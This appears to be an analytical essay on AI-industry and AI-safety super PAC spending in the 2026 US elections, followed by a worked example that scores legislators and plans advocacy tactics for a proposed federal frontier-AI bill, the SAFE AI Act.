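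Advertisers who want votes have good reason to run ads about subjects other than AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. A victory won with ads on other subjects isn't evidence of what the district thinks of AI, but the candidate and other politicians know who paid for them.

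### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th District, in the middle of Manhattan, is so Democratic that the party's primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Bores entered the race in October 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. A month later, Leading the Future promised to stop him in retaliation for his work on the RAISE Act. In an early advertisement, the group warned that state laws like this one would create a "chaotic patchwork".

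Bores was polling in single digits before the attack, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode. Groups that wanted stronger AI laws then spent heavily to defend him. On 23 June 2026 he came second of five candidates, within a few thousand votes of Micah Lasher, who won with 39%. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on building data centres.

According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, which Encode republished, gives only about $12 million for Public First but more than $18 million for all the groups supporting Bores. You Can Push Back spent $3.3 million of that total, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

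Bores's defenders outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and he still lost. That doesn't show that their money was useless, because former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher once worked, contributed $10 million to help Lasher. Bloomberg's contribution and Leading the Future's spending against Bores totaled about $18 million, roughly what the AI-safety side spent to support him. These figures exclude money the candidates raised themselves.

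Each side interpreted the result differently:

- Brad Carson of Public First called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise.
- Calvin said Leading the Future had entered the race as a frightening force and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear.
- Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought Carson was making excuses: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed".
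- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher could do the industry more harm.

Leading the Future did not mention Bores in its statement on election night. From the podium, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The attack achieved little as an attempt to replace a future lawmaker, because the seat went to Lasher, another sponsor of the same law. Lasher was the favourite throughout, so he might have won even if Leading the Future had spent nothing. Public First did not get the well-known champion it wanted either.

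Calvin says the backlash against the attack nearly won Bores the primary. Bores's rise fits that account, but voters also saw more than $18 million worth of messages in his favour, and a candidate can gain in a crowded race as undecided voters make up their minds. Nobody can tell from one primary how much an unanswered attack would have helped or hurt him. That matters for future sponsors of AI bills, because few of them can count on $18 million in support.

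### What the totals include

Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Industry groups spent $27.9 million of it, and AI-safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. The total comes from the news site Transformer's tally of independent expenditures (money spent for or against candidates without their cooperation) in federal records.

Stan gives a higher total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which may count more groups as AI super PACs. Both totals were published before the 3 December deadline for committees' post-election reports, so the final figures could be higher. Neither total includes spending on elections for state office, where Meta has its own super PACs in Texas and California.

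Much larger figures are usually totals of what donors gave. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to non-profits that do not have to name their donors. Some of that money paid for other things, and some has not been spent. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million left.

According to Transformer's figures, groups that want stronger AI rules spent about $1.60 on candidates for every dollar industry groups spent. A safety campaign would therefore be wrong to call itself hopelessly outspent in the 2026 elections, though companies still have far more lobbyists.

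### Who won in November

The table shows how candidates fared in the general election. It leaves out the safe seats that Leading the Future's candidates won.

| Group | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, candidates it supported | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), all Republicans |
| Public First, Democrats it supported | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None that Gage names |
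| Public First, Republicans it supported | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Tomorrow Together, candidates it opposed | None | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan |
| Guardrails Alliance, candidates it opposed | None | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (Democrat, California) |

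These records look different when safe seats are separated from contested ones. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates them for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake boasted of a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the likely winner, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending small amounts on candidates who are sure to win makes a group look powerful and may please those candidates, but it does not decide who sits in Congress.

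The AI groups also preferred safe seats after the primaries. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but days before the general election Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October. The total reached about $10 million. Press reports said $4.8 million of that was spent supporting Graham alone, while federal records as of 6 November showed $3.2 million. The winner of that race had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline".

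Wiener's victory comes closest to what a safety campaign might hope to achieve by replacing politicians. He wrote both of California's frontier AI bills and can now vote on whether Congress overrides the law he passed. But he may not have needed Public First's help, because he was already a well-known state senator in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win the seat.

### Money in a Democratic year

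The populists' record looks the most impressive, since all ten candidates they opposed lost. Gage counts eleven defeats because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wider swing.

Party labels alone predict almost all of the results. Gage names 21 races, outside the safe seats, in which AI groups spent money and a Republican faced a non-Republican. The Republican lost 20 of them. This held whether the AI money came from the industry or from people who want to regulate it, and whether it supported or attacked the Republican. The exception was Ricketts in Nebraska. Public First supported him, but Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his independent opponent, so Public First can't claim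 much of the credit.

Public First's own record supports the same point. It supported candidates of both parties for the same reason in the same year, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by the industry network, beat Singer, the Republican supported by the AI-safety network.

The Ohio Senate race also shows that the populists' victories prove little about the effect of money. White reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, but Brown still beat Husted. Since that spending did not save Husted, it is hard to know what the much smaller AI groups contributed to his defeat.

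Gomez is the only case that the swing between the parties cannot explain, because he was a Democratic congressman facing a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres. Guardrails Alliance opposed Gomez, Flint and Feely in a $1.2 million campaign (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Gomez's defeat is consistent with AI money having become a liability, but voters in a very left-wing district may have preferred Gonzales-Torres for many other reasons.

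Researchers could test this better by comparing each candidate's result with those of similar candidates whom no AI group attacked. If the populists' money worked, the Republicans they opposed should have done worse than others in comparable districts. No published analysis appears to have made this comparison yet, and one that did would still have to account for groups choosing to attack candidates who already look vulnerable.

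### Looking for silence

Leading the Future could lose all its close races and still get what it wants if other politicians became too nervous to regulate AI. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future warns politicians that they will face an attack if they regulate AI without the industry, while Public First promises to defend those who do.

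The best-informed claim that the warning worked is in Leicht's *The Flood*. He writes that congressional leaders have been encouraging members not to take a position on AI, and that some candidates have refused to engage with AI policy. He names none of them, perhaps because few people admit to being frightened. If he is right, money from both sides is responsible, because politicians have seen that it can turn any race into a fight about AI and they want to avoid one.

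Other evidence, however, suggests that election spending has not silenced candidates. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). After the June primaries, Axios described candidates who wanted AI safety laws as "far from silenced". Doug Fiefia had just won his Utah primary while attacking the super PACs, and Lasher had promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores.

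Both could be true, because criticising data centres is different from regulating frontier AI. The 130 races show that AI money did not deter Democrats from criticising the industry, but not whether anyone abandoned a bill on catastrophic risk.

Deterrence is also hard to detect because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. A researcher could count the sponsors of frontier AI bills in state legislatures before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future threatened Bores, and compare them with the sponsors of other technology bills. A decline in sponsors for only the AI bills would suggest fear, though the White House was also pressing states to drop such bills at the time.

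The threat seems to have weakened. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico after the primary that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale, and in November it mainly supported candidates it liked. White argues that super PACs have influence in Congress largely because members fear them, and that the cryptocurrency industry's losses have reduced that fear. Leading the Future has even fewer victories. But it has $20 million left and says that 2028 "will show who actually cares".

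Safety groups can deter politicians too. When Lori Trahan proposed a federal bill that combined independent audits with limits on state laws (preemption), Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against her. Leicht reports that they ignored the bill's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelit vigil for dead children. He doubts the bill would have passed anyway, but worries that politicians who care about AI safety will now be afraid to suggest unfamiliar compromises. If that happens, the advertisements will have helped campaigns that reject any preemption, but made a deal harder for other safety campaigns that would accept some in exchange for audits.

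### The backlash against the money

The spending itself became an issue early in the year. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March. Guardrails Alliance later used the spending's unpopularity by opposing candidates because Leading the Future had supported them.

A super PAC spends its money itself, so a candidate it supports can't send the money back. The candidate can only denounce the spending, and Guardrails Alliance gives them a reason to do so before voters hear about it from someone else.

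Voters did not always punish politicians for siding with the industry. In Utah's June primaries, Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, declined to oppose a huge data centre and beat a challenger who had tried to make it a central issue. The backlash may therefore be weaker in Republican primaries, although Fiefia won a Republican primary in Utah on the same day.

The clearest effect was on a donor. Greg and Anna Brockman had promised Leading the Future $50 million and paid half (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). At the end of September, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the rest. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

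Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to trace the decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff. Carson had already claimed in June that Public First's spending had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. The two explanations are compatible, since the Bores race gave employees a reason to be angry, but the staff were closer to Brockman and harder to ignore. On a strategy chart, they were the secondary target. A campaign that wanted to cut Leading the Future's budget by $25 million would have done better to talk to OpenAI's engineers than to raise the same amount to match it.

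### Leicht's warning about a flood of safety money

The AI-safety side may soon have far more to spend. Leicht expects many employees of frontier AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and some of them to want to spend their money on politics. He welcomes this but thinks the field isn't ready. Washington has only a handful of established AI-safety groups, with similar tactics and allies, so a sudden increase in money would go through a few conspicuous organizations.

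He argues that concentrated money attracts resistance. If "AI safety" means one cluster of organisations, opponents can easily raise money and run advertisements against it. Two rival networks also tend to fight in the same districts, because each wants to deny the other a victory. He believes a small amount of money can cancel out a much larger amount that has become a scandal.

Bores is his main example, but the primary supports only part of his argument. It did become an expensive contest between two networks, and $19 million did not elect Bores. It is weaker evidence that Leading the Future's $8 million cancelled out the rest, because Lasher led from the beginning and had Bloomberg's help.

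Leicht again wants donors to build many separate groups before the money arrives. One might speak to conservatives worried about national security, another to moderates who like technology but want a narrow law on frontier models, and a third to left-wing voters who would never trust a group with ties to an AI company. He accepts that these groups would sometimes fight each other. He also takes seriously the case for one large network. Democrats will probably write any strong AI law, the argument goes, and they can't risk offending unions and child-safety groups, so money for a separate conservative group is wasted. Public First's losses among Republicans seem to support this view, but 2026 was a bad year for almost any Republican in a close race, regardless of who funded the campaign.

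New groups would also need time to hire people whom politicians trust and to test their messages, so Leicht urges donors to start before they can sell their shares. Spreading the money more widely would not hide where it came from. An Anthropic engineer who funds a conservative safety group in 2027 would still be giving money earned from AI, and Guardrails Alliance, which also takes donations from AI workers, is teaching voters to ask about such money.

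## One federal bill, mapped from demand to tactic

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026 to regulate frontier AI companies. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws.

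| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a company needs before release | Tests, but no binding federal safety standard | The government's approval | A model that meets government safety standards |

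FRONTIER grew out of the draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. Obernolte and four others joined Trahan in introducing the first version in July, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. He has not formally signed on to the revised version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

SAFE is the most demanding of the three bills and the only one with a Republican sponsor, so it makes the best worked example. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, new powers to limit how fast a company's models gain ability and to require human oversight of their development. These powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

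Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it is signed. If President Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, those parts would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. The Commerce Secretary, currently Howard Lutnick, would almost immediately gain the power to halt a model in an emergency.

### The first demand

The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, but had not yet introduced a bill. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so the new Congress will make the important decisions.

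Several people must act to meet the demand "Pass SAFE". A campaign can start by asking for a hearing on the bill by 30 April 2027, which one person can grant. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) names House Energy and Commerce as the committee responsible for various AI matters. Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026) describes the committee's new direction under the Democrats. Its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, is in line to chair it.

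A hearing would be easy for Pallone to hold. In *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, the law firm K&L Gates (2026) expects Democratic control to bring more oversight and investigations anyway. But a hearing is only an early step toward a law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

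### Scoring the people who decide

The table scores eight people on SAFE. Position runs from −2, for someone who will fight the bill, to +2, for someone who will use their office to advance it. An influence score of 5 means the person can usually stop the bill alone. A committee chair gets 4 because party leaders can go around a chair. Someone who can sway a decision-maker or supply a scarce vote gets 3. The last score is the chance that 100 hours of the campaign's work would move the person to +2.

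All the scores are illustrative guesses, and a campaign with better contacts would choose different ones. The result is the number of steps the person still has to move, multiplied by influence and by the chance of moving them:

(2 − position) × influence × chance

| Person | Post from January | Position | Influence | Chance | Result per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Pallone | Likely chair, House Energy and Commerce | 0 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 |
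| Ted Lieu | House Democratic leadership | +1 | 3 | 40% | 1.20 |
| Maria Cantwell | Likely chair, Senate Commerce | +1 | 4 | 25% | 1.00 |
| John Curtis | Republican senator, Utah | 0 | 3 | 15% | 0.90 |
| Lori Trahan | Sponsor of FRONTIER | +1 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Hakeem Jeffries | Likely Speaker of the House | 0 | 5 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Chuck Schumer | Senate majority leader | +1 | 5 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Donald Trump | President | −2 | 5 | 1% | 0.20 |

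For Pallone, the sum is 2 × 4 × 0.20 = 1.6, or 0.016 for each hour.

**In the House**, Pallone scores 0 for position because he seems not to have commented on SAFE. He said at a 2023 hearing that AI regulation should rest on a strong privacy law, so he may want something on privacy in return for his support. Trahan sits on his committee and her bill is structured much like SAFE, but she would rather pass her own. She and Obernolte had no leadership role on the committee when they wrote the June draft, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out, so sponsoring a bill did not give either the power to schedule it.

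Lieu is the easiest to persuade. He signed a statement on extinction from AI years ago. *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027* (Williams, 2026) lists him among the new leaders. He opposed the June draft because "there's a lot of issues it does not cover" (860 AM The Answer, *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*), and SAFE covers more of them. But he also co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, which promised its own framework by the end of the year, so he may prefer that to somebody else's bill.

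Jeffries set up that commission but seems not to have taken a position on SAFE. Democrats nominated him for Speaker in November, according to PBS News' *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first* (2026). A Speaker can keep almost any bill off the floor but hears from every interest in the party, so 100 hours of work by a small group would rarely stand out.

**In the Senate**, Democrats chose Schumer as majority leader on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). In September he had asked for a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing, China and cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). The request shows concern, but not support for any particular bill.

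Cantwell helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. She has since joined 16 colleagues in asking Trump to negotiate AI guardrails with Xi Jinping (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). Her influence could shrink, because Senator John Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider a select committee on AI. He also suggested, in a letter to Schumer and Schumer's rival for the leadership, that senators consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). If Schumer agrees to a new committee, the campaign will have to add its chair to the map.

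Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so SAFE would need at least four Republicans. Curtis is a possible supporter because he broke with Trump in September to call for hearings with AI executives. Josh Hawley was pressing for a vote on his own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy planned to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Either might support SAFE or hold out for his own bill.

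**Trump** scores −2 because he has called concerns about AI a hoax, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports. However, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### When one score changes

If a campaign puts its chance of moving Trump at 10% instead of 1%, his result becomes 4 × 5 × 0.10 = 2.0, and he goes from last place to first. At 8% he would tie with Pallone. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from an 8% chance, but the top of the ranking depends on that difference. A 10% chance might be realistic for somebody whose calls Trump takes, since three callers persuaded him to cancel a signing in May. A group without that access would have to find such a person first.

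The formula also adds up support, but a bill has to pass every veto point. If Trump vetoed SAFE, supporters would need 67 senators to override him, including at least 11 Republicans, as well as two-thirds of the House. Winning over Pallone would then lead to a hearing but not a law. Supporters could get around this by attaching SAFE to a bill Trump badly wants, such as the annual defence bill, as Republican leaders tried to do with preemption.

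### The completed chart

This chart is for a hearing, with Pallone as the primary target. The campaign and its resources are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Long-term goal | The government can stop a dangerous model before anyone releases it |
| Intermediate goal | SAFE becomes law before the next Congress ends in January 2029 |
| Short-term goal | Pallone holds a hearing on SAFE by 30 April 2027 |
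| Resources | Four staff, $500,000, 60 volunteers in central New Jersey |
| What the organisation should gain | 200 members and ten people who can lead a meeting |
| Constituency | Hospital workers, patients and small-business owners in Pallone's district |
| Allies | Consumer and child-safety groups, SAFE's sponsors, Hickenlooper |
| Opponents | Leading the Future, a16z, White House officials |
| Primary target | Pallone |
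| Secondary target | Trahan |
| Tactics | An ally's letter asking for a date, then a meeting with 20 residents; a rally only if Pallone refuses |

SAFE's liability clause gives the bill its constituency. AI agents hacked companies in 2026, and a hospital or shop that suffers such an attack would want somebody to pay for the damage. Its staff don't have to believe that AI could cause human extinction to support SAFE, so an organiser in New Jersey has something to offer them now.

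Trahan is a secondary target because safety groups have already shown some power over her, through a petition and advertisements about preemption, and because Pallone has reason to listen to a member of his own committee. The campaign could ask her to merge FRONTIER with SAFE. If it attacked FRONTIER instead, Pallone could delay both bills until their supporters agreed.

The allies are easier to identify because they have already put their demands in writing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and at least 17 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, sent a letter to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent tests, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE appears to meet all three conditions, but FRONTIER fails the first.

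Anthropic does not fit into any single row. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's draft bill might have made it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's staff may be closer to SAFE than the company is. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a July statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The statement is a reason to approach the signatories about SAFE's limits on growth, but it is not evidence that they support its liability clause.

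### A tactic for each target

**Pallone should get the allies' letter.** He will have to choose between several AI bills, at least two of them from his own party, and he will want consumer groups on his side when he returns to privacy legislation. He will see from the letter which groups he would please by choosing SAFE. It should ask for a date, so that he cannot answer with general sympathy. Residents can then ask for a meeting in the district to show him that some of his own voters care. A rally outside his office would be a mistake at this stage, because he is neutral and hasn't refused anything, and it might put him on the defensive.

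**Lieu needs a briefing** soon, while his commission is still finishing its framework. The campaign should bring clauses on evaluators and liability that his staff can copy. A rally would add little, since he accepted years ago that AI is dangerous. The campaign doesn't need a donor to call him, because he already has reason to meet, and a call could do harm if the donor's money came from an AI company.

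**A rally could suit Cantwell.** She agrees with much of what the campaign wants, but she has many other priorities, and Microsoft and Amazon are both large employers in Washington state. She would learn nothing new from another letter. A full hall in Seattle would show her that voters will thank her for introducing a Senate version of SAFE. The campaign should invite her to speak, but book the hall only if it is confident of filling it, because a nearly empty one would suggest that she could delay the bill without political risk.

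**For Curtis, the best opening is a call from a donor in Utah**, preferably a conservative who runs a business. The call may get a meeting, but nothing suggests that it would change his vote, so the donor should bring an ally, such as Maloy or Governor Spencer Cox. Maloy says SAFE leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. That matters in Utah because the White House killed an AI bill there. The letter that suits Pallone could fail with Curtis, who might see Public Citizen's name on it and conclude that SAFE was a Democratic project. A rally would have little force because Curtis does not face voters again until 2030, which also gives him more freedom than most Republicans to annoy Trump.

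### Four people with the same chart

The case for each approach leads to a different first move.

| Who fills in the chart | Where they start | What they would rescore | First tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate of direct briefing | Every office on Pallone's committee | A higher chance for members nobody has briefed | A meeting, then a request for a public statement |
| Movement organiser | Pallone's district | A lower chance for everyone until voters organise | Local meetings |
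| Coalition builder | Trahan and the groups that signed the letter | A higher chance for anyone who needs those groups | One merged bill with a joint letter behind it |
| Opponent of SAFE | Republican senators | The chance of losing each supporter | A lighter federal law that overrides state laws |

The briefer's workload is the easiest to estimate. ControlAI's small American team reached about ten congressional offices a month. Pallone's committee has more than 50 members, so a team of that size would need about five months to reach them all and would miss the April deadline. It could start with the Democrats, who will form the majority. Members who had made public statements might then ask Pallone for the hearing themselves.

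The organiser and the briefer disagree about how many requests a local group would make. Suppose it takes 400 hours to build a group in New Jersey, and another 100 hours of work then has a 30% chance of winning Pallone over. The first request yields 2 × 4 × 0.30 = 2.4 for 500 hours, or 0.48 per 100 hours, far below the 1.6 in the table. But the group still exists afterwards and can press for a committee vote or a floor vote. If each later request also took 100 hours and was worth as much, the average would reach 1.6 after eight requests in total.

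The organiser would reply that 20% is too high an estimate for Pallone without voters behind the request. If his real chance is 5%, approaching him directly yields only 0.4 per 100 hours, and organising is better even on the first request. So a campaign should test the 20% estimate before it spends the 400 hours. It could ask Pallone's staff for a hearing and see whether they name a condition that doesn't involve his voters.

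A coalition builder would worry more about two safety bills competing for Pallone's time than about his private views. The joint letter gives the builder leverage, because its signers called their three conditions a minimum and Trahan's bill lacks one of them. The signers also wrote that whistleblower protections and safeguards for children who use chatbots deserve attention. Adding these to SAFE could bring in parents' groups, but it would also give opponents more clauses to attack and make it easy for legislators to pass the child-safety part alone.

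**An opponent has better arguments against SAFE than against California's disclosure law.** SAFE would add a federal regulator without removing any state's rules, so it wouldn't end the patchwork a16z complains about. Liability for unintended actions could also fall heavily on developers of open models. An opponent could offer Republicans an alternative similar to the federal framework that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) describes in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, which would protect people from emerging risks and keep America ahead.

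Such an offer could be substantial. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. Some safety groups might accept that exchange, but those that signed the joint letter would have to give up their third condition to do so.

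The opponent would also count votes differently. If Democrats hold 56 seats and Republicans hold 44, opponents can lose three Republicans and still have the 41 senators they need to block the bill. The opponent would rank people by how far each person's position could fall, using the formula (position + 2) × influence × chance. Trump scores zero because he is already at −2. If the opponent gives itself a 30% chance of turning Curtis against SAFE, he scores 2 × 3 × 0.30 = 1.8.

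Maloy would rank close behind him. She is at +2, so with an influence of 2 and a 20% chance of changing her mind, she scores 4 × 2 × 0.20 = 1.6. Without her, SAFE would have no Republican sponsor. The supporters' formula gives her a score of zero because she already backs the bill, so a campaign that followed it strictly would spend no time helping her withstand a call from the White House.
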